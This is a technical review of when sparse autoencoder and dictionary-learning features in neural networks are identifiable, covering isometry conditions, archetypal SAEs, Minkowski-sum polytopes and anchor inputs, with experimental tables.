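Nelson and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about two SAEs trained on the same data, each with k active features per input. They allow negative strengths, so they identify directions only up to sign. The theorem has four main conditions:

1. For every feature, two observed supports share that feature and nothing else. For every pair of features, two disjoint supports contain one each.
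2. On each observed support, the strengths vary freely enough to fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions.
3. The dictionary satisfies an approximate restricted isometry property.
4. The reconstruction error on every input is below a small bound.

The restricted isometry property comes from compressed sensing. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, so the dictionary roughly preserves lengths. With δ below one, no small group of features is linearly dependent. Checking every possible group is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for features in the union of two supports that actually occur. This approximate version can hold even if the dictionary contains nearly parallel directions, as long as they never appear in such a union.

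The proof compares the SAEs support by support. Inputs that have support S in the first SAE and T in the second lie close to the subspaces of both supports, so these subspaces must nearly coincide. If two supports in the first SAE share only feature i, their counterparts in the second must overlap in a single direction. The isometry property ensures that exactly one feature supplies this direction, and that feature is the match for i. Once all the features have matches, the codes must also nearly agree.

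Condition 2 originally required only one sufficiently varied batch of inputs per support. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that this was too weak, because the inputs in the batch must also share a support in the second SAE. The stronger condition fixes this gap in the proof.

Condition 4 requires a very small error. For k = 40, the error must stay below 1% of the length of the longest input even with the most generous constant, and below 10⁻³³ of that length with the constant in the proof. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a real language model has a typical error of about 41%. The theorem therefore describes the limit as the error approaches zero, and its guarantee does not extend to SAEs in use today.

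### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Their counterexample puts four features in one plane, with directions that could be, for example, (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (1, 1) can be written as the first two features at strength 1 each or the last two at about 0.75 each. Either pair can produce any vector in the plane if strengths may be negative. Two SAEs can therefore have identical dictionaries and reconstructions while activating entirely different features.

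The theorem establishes that such dictionaries exist, but not that they are typical. In the proof, all the feature directions lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which is an extreme arrangement. The approximate isometry property excludes this arrangement when both pairs occur, because the union of the pairs is linearly dependent.

### Nearly perfect on synthetic data, much weaker on real models

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE, adding them one after another. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the k strengths that are largest in absolute value, which allows negative strengths. The second adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary toward the isometry property. The third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its code in five steps, which helps it correct for interference.

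All experiments used 768 dimensions, 4,096 features and k = 40. The synthetic data came from a known dictionary whose directions were either independent and random or grouped in clusters. The real activations came from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. In each cell below, the first number is the average absolute cosine between matched directions in two training runs. The second is the overlap between the sets of active features, measured as intersection over union.

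| SAE | Random directions | Clustered directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606, 0.113 | 0.633, 0.149 | 0.813, 0.398 | 0.836, 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935, 0.487 | 0.804, 0.393 | 0.873, 0.631 | 0.862, 0.524 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.933, 0.487 | 0.843, 0.497 | 0.858, 0.526 | 0.846, 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.932, 0.873 | 0.797, 0.375 | 0.807, 0.356 |

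On random directions, similarity rises from 0.606 to 0.999. Much of the first jump is probably due to how the data were made. The true strengths were equally likely to be positive or negative, so an SAE restricted to positive strengths would need two units per feature, or 8,192 in total, and the TopK SAE had only 4,096. The improvement from the five-step encoder is more informative. The dictionary learned without it was already good, as shown by a separate search algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, which recovered codes from that dictionary with an overlap of 0.913, while the simple encoder reached only 0.487.

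The proof cannot explain this success because it relies on comparing many inputs that have the same support. There are about 10⁹⁶ possible supports and the SAE was trained on only 82 million inputs, so practically no two of them can have had the same support. Training must have used some statistical regularity that does not depend on supports repeating exactly.

On real activations, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but was less stable than plain TopK. An overlap of 0.375 on Pythia means that two runs agree on roughly 22 of the 40 active features. AbsTopK was the most stable on Pythia, with runs agreeing on about 31. As intended, the isometry penalty reduced the sum of squared cosines between each feature and the others likely to be active from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected for random directions. The penalty also made the codes more stable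 on DINOv2, but less stable on Pythia.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main obstacle, and add that 4,096 features may be too few to represent the data. Real activations might also lack an exact sparse dictionary, in which case lower error would not necessarily make the results of two runs more similar.

### Low co-occurrence and averaging

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves an identifiability theorem that does not need repeated supports. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* assumes non-negative strengths and imposes four conditions, stated for a growing number of features m:

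- Each input has at most s active features, where s stays fixed as m grows.
- When a feature is active, its average strength does not shrink toward zero.
- Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√m.
- The cosine between any two feature directions approaches zero.

There can be more features than dimensions, and the analyst does not need to know how many features there are. The proof constructs linear combinations of inputs that nearly equal the individual feature directions. The simplest is the average of all the inputs that contain feature i. Feature i contributes to every input in this average, while each other feature contributes only to the inputs where it occurs with i.

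For example, suppose each input has three active features, chosen at random from 4,096, with equal strengths and random directions. The unwanted part of the average is about 3% as long as the part from feature i. With 40 active features it would be 61% as long, but subtracting the average of all inputs removes most of it.

Low co-occurrence also implies the kind of isolation that Nelson and colleagues use. If two random inputs both contain feature i, the probability that they share another feature is at most s − 1 times the largest co-occurrence rate. With s = 3 and 4,096 features, this probability is well below 3%.

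This condition is hard for real features to meet. The threshold 1/√m is 1.6% for 4,096 features and 0.28% for 131,072. Nested features violate it because "dog" is active every time "labrador" is. A feature that is active independently of the others also violates it if it is active on more than that share of inputs, which may well be true of "is in French".

As with separability, uniqueness depends on the assumptions, so the theorem excludes only rival dictionaries that satisfy the same four conditions. It also permits feature splitting, in which a rival replaces one feature with several whose non-negative combination points in nearly the same direction.

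### What training provably recovers

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* also proves that a training algorithm finds the features when the data meet these conditions and the feature directions have independent Gaussian coordinates. The features must also have roughly similar frequencies and sometimes be strong. After a fixed number of steps, each feature has its own unit, and the cosine between the unit's direction and the feature's direction approaches one as m grows.

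The algorithm is a simplified SAE in which only the directions of the units change. All units share a fixed negative bias, and the output is so small that the units do not affect one another. With enough random units, every feature has a unit that starts closer to it than to any other feature. The negative bias keeps that unit mostly inactive unless its feature is present. Each training step moves the unit toward a weighted average of the inputs that activate it, so training performs the averaging described above without labeled inputs.

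With three active features of equal strength, the theorem requires on the order of m³ units, or about 69 billion for m = 4,096 features. In simulations where the units do interact, about three per feature can be enough. Once one unit has learned a feature, it removes that feature from the remaining error, so other units are less likely to learn it too.

The simulations support the co-occurrence threshold. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered fell sharply as the largest co-occurrence rate approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

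The guarantee does not cover Group Bias Adaptation, the version meant for language models, which adjusts the biases and gives different groups of units different target frequencies. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it produced more consistent features across three runs than TopK. An SAE with an ordinary penalty on total activation strength was even more consistent in three of four comparisons.

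### Which assumption does the work

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a common form for such results. Suppose two models explain the same activations, and some map τ turns the codes of the first into the codes of the second. The second model's codes and dictionary must still satisfy the assumptions made about each. The features are identifiable if reordering and rescaling are the only maps that meet this requirement.

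The framework first requires that different permitted codes always give different activations. Superposition violates this unless the assumptions restrict the codes. For sparse dictionary learning, Squires and Ravikumar allow at most s active features and require every 2s columns of D to be linearly independent, which makes the codes recoverable. The map τ must then send each s-dimensional set of codes to another such set. Because the supports overlap, the axis of each feature is the intersection of all the sets that contain it, so τ must also send axes to axes. This identifies the features up to reordering and rescaling.

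As stated, this result assumes anchor inputs, because it requires every set of up to s features to occur with positive probability. The argument also works without them, since sets of exactly s features are enough. But all of those sets must occur, which is unrealistic if some features exclude each other. Nelson and colleagues require only enough sets to isolate each feature and separate each pair.

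The framework also covers independent component analysis, which assumes statistical independence instead of sparsity. A rotation of independent Gaussian strengths cannot be detected from the activations, so at most one feature's strength may be Gaussian. The version that Squires and Ravikumar treat requires linearly independent directions, which excludes superposition.

They do not analyze anchors, scattering or low co-occurrence, but the same division between codes and dictionaries applies:

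| What the codes must provide | What the dictionary must satisfy | More features than dimensions? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anchor input for every feature, with strengths that sum to one | No direction is in the convex hull of the others | Yes | Linear program |
| Sufficiently scattered strengths | Linearly independent directions | No | Non-convex search with small linear programs |
| All sets of s features | Every 2s directions are linearly independent | Yes | No specific algorithm |
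| Supports that isolate each feature | Approximate isometry on observed supports | Yes | SAE training, without a guarantee of success |
| Low co-occurrence | Cosines near zero | Yes | SAE training, with a guarantee for a simplified version |

Of the assumptions considered here, only the anchor assumption comes with a convex method. The conditions on the dictionary are also hard to verify. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking them on a trained SAE's decoder, but finding the smallest linearly dependent set of its columns is NP-hard. The decoder's coherence gives a quick lower bound on the size of that set, but the bound is often too low to be useful.

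### Changing the network

Researchers can train a dictionary to have good geometry. In Miller and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a penalty on overlapping directions made name swaps more reliable, but the experiment changed the language model as well as the SAE. They trained the SAE with the penalty, fixed its decoder, and inserted it after layer 13 of 26 so that all information had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the model around it with small low-rank updates.

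This partly avoids the identification problem. The later layers receive only the SAE decoder's output, so the decoder's directions are the ones the modified network uses at that point. It is still unclear whether each direction stands for a single concept, because the penalty changes the angles between features but not which features occur together.

The computation was modest, taking about 24 hours on four 80 GB GPUs. To limit it, Miller and colleagues applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step, which covers about one in 4,000 feature pairs.

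The effect on capability is less clear. Adding the penalty did not change accuracy on math problems, but the comparison model also had to pass every activation through an SAE with 20 active features, so this result does not measure the effect of the SAE itself. The models were also fine-tuned on math problems, so the result may not apply to general use.

The benefits were uneven too. Swapping a name should leave the rest of the text unchanged. By a measure of shared word order, the new text preserved 77.3% of the original with the strongest penalty and 76.3% with no penalty, but only 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties.

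Another version of the Welch bound sets a minimum for the total overlap between features. The squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to at least m/d − 1 on average, or about 27 for the 65,536 features here. The penalty can spread this overlap evenly, so that the 20 active features interfere little with one another, but only fewer features or more dimensions would lower the minimum.

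## Dictionaries built from observed activations

Each dictionary direction that anchor recovery returns is an activation vector the network produced. Other methods are less strict and build each direction by averaging observed activations, or fit a shape with a few corners to the data. Whether these methods also guarantee a unique dictionary depends on how many other dictionaries their constraints exclude.

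### Non-negative strengths alone

Semi-non-negative factorization, which Shafran and colleagues applied to the neurons of language models, is a useful baseline because it does not tie the directions to the data. It requires only non-negative strengths, and that is never enough to make a dictionary of two or more features unique. Suppose the true features A and B have strengths a and b on some input. Then

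aA + bB = a(A − ½B) + (b + ½a)B.

The right-hand side uses a rival dictionary that replaces A with A − ½B. Its strengths are non-negative on every input, so it fits any data that the true dictionary fits, even if both features have anchor inputs. (This argument and the uncited calculations below are original.) Ordinary NMF excludes the rival if A − ½B has a negative entry, but semi-non-negative factorization allows it.

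Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest entries of each direction, which excludes some rival dictionaries but does not guarantee that only one remains. Their algorithm also starts from random numbers, so different starts can lead to different results.

The features are still useful for steering. To compare them with SAE features, Shafran and colleagues gave a model the words "I think that", added or subtracted a feature at seven strengths, and had GPT-4o-mini score the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. With 100 features per layer, the method outperformed the SAEs in every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of 72 neutral sentences from that of 72 sentences about the concept. The public SAEs in this comparison divide a layer into far more features, so 100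 chosen at random may be narrow or obscure. The method also outperformed SAEs with the same training data and number of features, which are a fairer comparison.

Good steering does not identify the true dictionary, though. The features for the days of the week, which have a shared core and exclusive neurons, are an example. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0, while amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered most of the others. One dictionary could therefore have seven features that each include the core, and another could have a "weekday" feature plus seven smaller ones. Both would fit the same activations, and the directions in both would steer the model.

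### Keeping directions inside the hull

Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, rules out replacing A with A − ½B. It requires each direction, called an archetype, to be a weighted average of data points, and each data point to be approximately a weighted average of archetypes. If the fit is exact, the archetypes and the data have the same convex hull, so every corner of that hull must be an archetype. If the corners are anchor inputs, one per feature, and the analyst allows exactly that many archetypes, the dictionary is unique, even under superposition.

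*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) keeps only half of this. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of activation vectors, but an ordinary SAE encoder computes the strengths, which can add up to any total. An exact fit therefore makes the cone spanned by the dictionary match the cone spanned by the activations, but their convex hulls can still differ. If the features are linearly independent, matching cones are enough to recover them, because every anchor input lies on an extreme ray and the dictionary must include a direction along each such ray. When features far outnumber dimensions, the cone usually has no extreme rays, and this argument fails.

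The usual preprocessing weakens the constraint further. Subtracting the average activation moves the origin to the mean of the data, which lies strictly inside their hull. A short enough vector in any direction that the data span then satisfies the constraint, so the constraint limits the length of a decoder vector but not its direction within that span. In the pentagon, for example, the rival dictionaries with three features all satisfy the constraint if their vectors are short enough.

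A corner is a special point, but every direction contains points inside the hull. No separability theorem applies to an archetypal SAE, because nothing in the method requires its directions to be corners. (Requiring corners would not be enough either, since under superposition the corners may be mixtures.)

The practical version moves even further from anchors. For DINOv2, one pass over ImageNet yields more than 250 million activation vectors, too many to average over at each training step. Fel and colleagues replaced the data with 32,000 centroids, each the average of a cluster of similar activations. A centroid can stand in for an anchor input only if every activation in its cluster is pure. The paper also introduces a relaxed version that lets each direction lie up to a distance δ outside the hull of the centroids.

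The main result is that the relaxed version was more stable across training runs than a TopK SAE. With 2,000 features on DINOv2, the average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for the TopK SAE, and the two explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%). Semi-non-negative factorization was about as stable, at 0.925, but explained only 67% of the variance.

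A theorem in the paper is meant to explain this stability. It bounds the distance between two archetypal dictionaries by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks to zero as the two datasets become identical, but the second does not shrink and is at least as large as the greatest possible distance between two dictionaries in the hull. Any two such dictionaries therefore satisfy the bound, however different they are.

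Fel and colleagues also tested whether the method recovers known objects. They made twelve sets of 2,000 images, each image a collage of four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, and allowed one feature per object. They checked how well a threshold on the best feature predicted whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 95% of the time and a TopK SAE 81%. The difference is substantial, since always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the pool.

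But the test has far fewer features than dimensions, so it does not involve superposition of the objects. It also has no anchor inputs, because every image contains four objects. If each activation is the sum of its objects' directions, all at the same strength, any average of activations also contains at least four objects. Before centering, the average activation over all images with a ruby contains the ruby at full strength and, in a pool of 20 objects, each other object at about 16%. This average may detect rubies well enough for the benchmark, which measures only detection, even though it is not the ruby's own direction.

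In a third test, Fel and colleagues compared learned directions with the directions an image classifier uses for its classes. With 32,000 features on ConvNeXt, the average best match was 0.17 for TopK, 0.40 for the strict archetypal SAE and 0.56 for the version with δ = 1. The archetypal design helped, but the version with the most freedom to leave the hull did best.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, suggest that confining an archetypal SAE's directions to the convex hull of activations can blur related features. In their model, "apple" and "banana" have directions v + αr₁ and v + αr₂, where v represents "fruit" and r₁ and r₂ are specific to each. They argue heuristically that an average of activations cannot equal a pure "apple", so an archetypal SAE should replace the separate fruit directions with a single "fruit" direction sooner than other SAEs. The argument holds only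 if no fruit ever occurs alone. But in their simulations, each fruit is active independently with probability 0.3. With 16 fruits and 20,000 samples, about 28 samples would contain only apple, and their activations would equal apple's direction exactly.

### Where the stability comes from

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the reported stability mainly to a shared starting point. In the reference code, each decoder direction starts at one of the centroids, and every run uses the same centroids. The dictionaries being compared are therefore identical before training, although the encoder weights and the order of the data vary. Ordinary SAEs initialized with the same random decoder would also start with zero distance between their dictionaries.

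Brzozowski and Chung tested the effect of the starting point separately from that of the hull constraint. They ran the public example, which uses DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, and repeated it on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distance below is one minus the average cosine between matched directions, so lower values mean greater stability.

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance | Pythia: variance explained |
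|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal without the constraint, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The last two rows agree because an archetypal SAE without the constraint is a TopK SAE that starts from centroids. When both versions started from centroids, removing the constraint made the dictionaries more stable and the reconstructions more accurate.

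A further experiment trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts. If the data lead independent runs toward one solution, their dictionaries should become more similar during training. On Pythia, with 4,096 features and 50 million tokens, the average distance from each direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs, it fell to 0.17. Runs with the archetypal constraint therefore still converged, but no faster than runs without it.

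This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the archetypal SAE. It started from random averages of the centroids, and after centering, an average of thousands of centroids is close to zero. Some of the slow convergence could be due to that starting point rather than the constraint.

The choice of metric is a separate problem, because if all activations share a large average component, directions built from them have high cosines even when they differ in everything else. The average cosine between two centroids was 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia before centering, and practically zero on both after. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the data, which would remove the shared component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Their own table uses centered data, so the effect of the starting point does not depend on whether Fel and colleagues standardized theirs.

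The ablation covers one class of images, one layer of one language model and one set of training parameters, so it does not directly explain the 0.927 from the full ImageNet experiment. It also does not address the object and classifier tests, and Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about the method's other merits. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Still, a comparison in which one method always starts from the same dictionary is poor evidence that the data determine the result. Practitioners who want repeatable features could get them with less computation by starting a TopK SAE from centroids, much as feature anchoring guides training with supplied directions.

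### Sums of several polytopes

A single list of directions may be the wrong model of activations. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and found that its directions were more clustered than nearly orthogonal features would be. The activations for the patches of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional set. To explain these findings, they propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which archetypes belong to groups such as animals, colors and textures. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, and the activation is the sum of these averages. A patch of fur might be close to "rabbit" among the animals and "brown" among the colors.

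The weighted averages within a group fill a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The set of all sums of one point from each polytope is called their Minkowski sum. Attention layers produce sums of this kind, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads after a linear map. But those vectors change from image to image, so each image has its own polytopes, and this argument does not establish that one fixed set of archetypes works for all images.

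*Into the Rabbit Hull* acknowledges that the experimental evidence is preliminary. Archetypal analysis with only ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches with less error than an SAE. This suggests that the patches of an image lie close to a simple polytope. However, archetypal analysis had the advantage of using different archetypes for each image, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all images.

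If the hypothesis is right, the activations generally do not determine the archetypes. Two small polygons are enough to see why:

| One part | The other part |
|---|---|
| Triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | Triangle with corners (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | Segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |

Adding every point of one triangle to every point of the other gives a hexagon with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 1). Adding the square and the segment gives the same hexagon. An analyst who sees only the hexagon cannot tell whether the network combines three animals with three colors or four animals with two colors. Sliding the two triangles equally far in opposite directions also leaves the hexagon unchanged, so the hexagon doesn't determine the positions of the archetypes either.

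This is because the distance a Minkowski sum extends in any direction is the total of the distances its parts extend, and the data contain only the totals. Searching for corners does not help, because each corner of the hexagon is the sum of an archetype from one triangle and an archetype from the other. Even an analyst who knows both triangles cannot always recover the code, because the center of the hexagon, (1, 1), is the sum of three different pairs of corners, one from each triangle.

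The ambiguity would be smaller if only one group contributed to some inputs. That group's polytope would then appear by itself in the data, much as a feature's direction appears in an anchor input. *Into the Rabbit Hull* concludes instead that concept extraction needs more than the activations of one layer. It suggests separating the parts of the sum using attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which contain information about which contributions went into it.

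### Simplices inside groups of features

Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to isolate one polytope before looking for its corners. Simplices with few corners, such as triangles, are the most promising candidates because they most closely resemble a topic model.

Suppose a network stores the probabilities that a passage is in the first, second or third person. These probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, like the topic shares of a document. If the network represents them as an average of three vectors, weighted by the probabilities, the activations lie in a triangle. Three vectors in thousands of dimensions can easily be linearly independent, so the group need not have superposition within it. An anchor input is a context for which the network assigns all the probability to one answer. If each answer has such a context, the three vectors are the corners of the data, and the anchor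 theorem applies.

As in topic models, linear independence also makes the strengths unique, and *The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) proves that the best-fitting strengths are still unique when the fit is inexact. Because the weights sum to one, affine independence is enough, so the three corners of a triangle give unique weights even in a plane.

Small transformers trained on artificial sequences store such probabilities, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested this on more realistic data. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states steered its word choices, then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text. A linear readout from the new model explained 49% of the variance in an ideal observer's probabilities. It picked the correct state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.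 However, the variable had a 5% chance of changing state at every token, so no state could have a probability above 95% before each new token. A single token also usually gave little evidence about the state. The data may therefore come near the corners, but exact anchor inputs are unlikely.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B without knowing the hidden variables. The starting point was a public SAE for layer 20 with 16,384 features. The search had four steps:

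1. Cluster the decoder directions into 512 or 768 groups, so that each group lies close to a low-dimensional subspace.
2. For each promising group, compute its contribution to the activations and fit simplices with two to seven corners.
3. Keep the groups whose fit stops improving much after three or more corners. This left 13 groups, with 4 to 26 features each.
4. Test whether positions in the simplex predict the model's next token, and whether moving the activation toward a corner changes its output.

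Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on a mixture of five known hidden processes. With the best settings, each process had its own cluster, and the clusters explained between 31% and 89% of the variance in the true probabilities or states, with an average of 61%. For the three processes whose probabilities form a triangle, the method found the correct number of corners. These scores show that clustering can separate several hidden variables, but they do not measure whether the fitted corners were in the right places.

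In a real model, a simplex can appear where there is no mixture. For example, three features might each cover a different kind of context, with only one active at a time, and their contributions would still fit in a triangle. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. To detect it, he predicted the log-probabilities of 50 tokens from the position in the simplex, then from the best single feature in the group. He takes more accurate predictions from the position as evidence of a real mixture.

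Five of the 13 groups passed. Three passed on inputs near the corners and four on inputs in the interior, including two that passed on both. According to the results table, none of three randomly assembled control groups passed, but the table's caption mentions one that did.

The test is not decisive, because a position combines information from all the features in a group but is compared with only one of them. Suppose three kinds of context are equally common and never mix, and the log-probability of some token is −1, −2 and −3 in them. The position identifies the context, so it explains all the variance. The best single feature separates only one context from the other two and explains 75%. The position therefore explains more than any single feature even though this is pure tiling. Comparing the position with all the group's features together would be fairer.

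Levinson ran the steering test only on groups for which a language model could recognize at least two of the corners from their descriptions. Eight groups qualified, including only one of the five that had passed the predictive test, so the other four never had a steering test. The one that qualified had the highest steering score, 0.419, but the control groups scored up to 0.358. One of the 13 groups therefore has support from both tests.

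The successful group has six features, and its corners seem to correspond to third, first and second person. The second-person corner is doubtful because the evaluating model recognized text near it only 7% of the time, although 78% of the near-corner examples were there. Without that corner, the triangle becomes a line between third and first person, and Levinson excluded two-cornered shapes from the search because they are no different from an ordinary linear feature. Inside the triangle, where a mixture should matter most, the best single feature predicted better than the position did.

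The anchor guarantee does not apply to the pipeline either, even for a true triangle. The pipeline takes its groups from an SAE whose dictionary may not be unique, and it fits the simplices with a neural network that can bend them. The anchor theorem assumes that every activation is a weighted average of the corners, but a curved map can fit the same data with the corners in different places.

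## Whether trained networks supply inputs with a single active feature

Nobody can simply count the anchor inputs in a trained network, because counting the active features on an input requires a dictionary that already lists them. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Topic models offer a useful comparison, since researchers have tested the corresponding assumption about words on real text. (The uncited calculations in this section are original.)

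### Anchor words in real text

In 2012, when the assumption was new to topic modeling, Arora and colleagues passed on a suggestion from machine learning colleagues that real topics have many anchor words each. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012) reported a less encouraging experiment later that year in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*. They used Gibbs sampling, which does not assume anchor words, to fit 100 topics to 295,000 *New York Times* articles and another 100 to 1,100 abstracts from a machine learning conference. They then generated artificial documents from the fitted topics, so they knew the right answer. Their anchor-based methods recovered the topics with some error, even with exact word-pair frequencies, as if from infinitely many documents. The error fell to zero or close to it after they gave each topic an artificial anchor word.

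The fitted topics therefore lacked a full set of exact anchors. But Gibbs sampling usually gives every word at least a tiny probability in every topic, which rules out exact anchors in advance. The experiment also does not measure how close the original topics came to having exact anchors, because each artificial anchor was as probable as the most common word in its topic.

Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Most large topic models are approximately separable*, require only near-anchors, words whose probability in every other topic is at most λ times their probability in their own topic. Ding (2015), in *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure*, proves that random topics almost always have near-anchors once the vocabulary is large enough compared with the number of topics. He also simulated topics at the sizes of five real text collections, with 12,419 to 141,043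 words and 50 or 100 topics. At λ = 0.01, between 99.6% and 100% of the simulated topic matrices had a near-anchor for every topic.

The criterion is loose enough that, with 100 topics, a near-anchor's probabilities in the other 99 can add up to 0.99 times its probability in its own topic. If all topics are equally common, almost half of the word's occurrences could then come from other topics. The simulated topics are also independent draws from a prior that concentrates each topic on few words, whereas real topics such as politics and the economy share vocabulary.

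A different prior gives the opposite result. Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*, drew topics that spread their probability more evenly over at most 150 words. With three or more topics and a larger vocabulary, almost none of the resulting frequency tables had an exact factorization with anchors. The results of simulations with random topics therefore depend mostly on the choice of prior, and the question can be settled only with real text.

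Freyaldenhoven and colleagues developed a statistical test for anchors in real text. They prove that a frequency table has a factorization with anchors exactly when the constraints of Bittorf and colleagues' linear program have a solution. Their test measures how far the observed frequencies are from satisfying those constraints and compares the distance with the sampling noise. They applied it to transcripts of 148 meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates. At the 5% level, the test rejected the existence of anchors for the discussions of policy strategy, with 150 terms and five topics, but not for the discussions of economic conditions, with 200 terms and four topics.

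The rejection is the more informative result because the test wrongly rejected anchors in at most 4% of simulations. When anchors were missing from simulated data with four topics and 150 words, the test detected this only 3% of the time, so its failure to reject in the other collection is weak evidence that anchors exist there. The rejection may not apply to the full transcripts, however, because reducing the vocabulary to 150 terms could have removed specialized words that were anchors.

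### How often a feature would occur alone by chance

Studies of activations usually start with L0, the average number of active features per input. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Miller and colleagues used 20 active features for Gemma 2 2B, and Nelson and colleagues used 40 for Pythia-160M and DINOv2. The researchers chose these numbers. With a TopK SAE and k = 40, an input can look like an anchor only if 39 of the selected strengths are zero.

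Activation frequencies carry more information. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They grouped the features by frequency and compared each feature with its closest match in a second training run:

| Active on, per million tokens | Number of features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
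| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Adding up the lower and upper ends of these ranges puts the average number of active features between about 6 and 126 per token.

Let L be the average number of active features per input. The middle column below extends the earlier estimate for independent features, in which a share of about L·e^(−L) of inputs have exactly one active feature. The last column instead lets the expected number of active features vary between inputs, following an exponential distribution with mean L, which gives a share of L/(L + 1)².

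| Average number active, L | Share with exactly one, equally busy inputs | Share with exactly one, varying inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5% |
| 40 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.4% |

Separability needs only one anchor input per feature, so a small share of such inputs could be enough in a large dataset. If every input has the same expected number L of other active features, a feature that is active on a fraction p of N inputs should occur alone about N·p·e^(−L) times. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors. In a dataset of that size, a feature that is active once per thousand inputs is likely to occur alone at least once only if L is below about 16. With L = 40, it would take about 2 × 10²⁰ inputs. More data eventually produces anchors at any L, much as a larger vocabulary does in Ding's theorem, but the amount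 required grows exponentially with L.

With varying inputs, the same feature would occur alone about 4,800 times in 8 billion inputs, even at L = 40. The exponential distribution is only an illustration, but it shows that we can infer almost nothing about anchors from an average L0. The availability of anchors depends on how many inputs have very few active features, and on which features those are. If these inputs are mostly punctuation marks, they can supply anchors for punctuation features but for few others.

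### Where features might occur nearly alone

Real features are not independent, and those that exclude each other are the most promising candidates for having anchor inputs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) point out that short token sequences exclude each other by definition, since exactly one two-token sequence ends at any position in a text. If a layer stored only features for two-token sequences, every input would be an anchor input, no matter how many sequences the layer stored.

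Gurnee and colleagues also argue that superposition is strongest in roughly the first quarter of a language model's layers. The neurons there tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an idealized model of sequence detection in superposition predicts. Early layers may therefore have the fewest anchor neurons and the most anchor inputs. These conditions occur together because features that are never active at the same time cannot interfere with each other, so a network loses little by storing them along overlapping directions.

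Whether the first layer of the Pythia models has anchor inputs depends on what counts as a feature. Neurons in this layer depend only on the current token, so the layer produces just one activation vector for each token in the vocabulary. If each token is a feature, every vector comes from an anchor input. If the features are properties such as "is capitalized" and "is a verb", many tokens have several of them, and a property might never occur alone.

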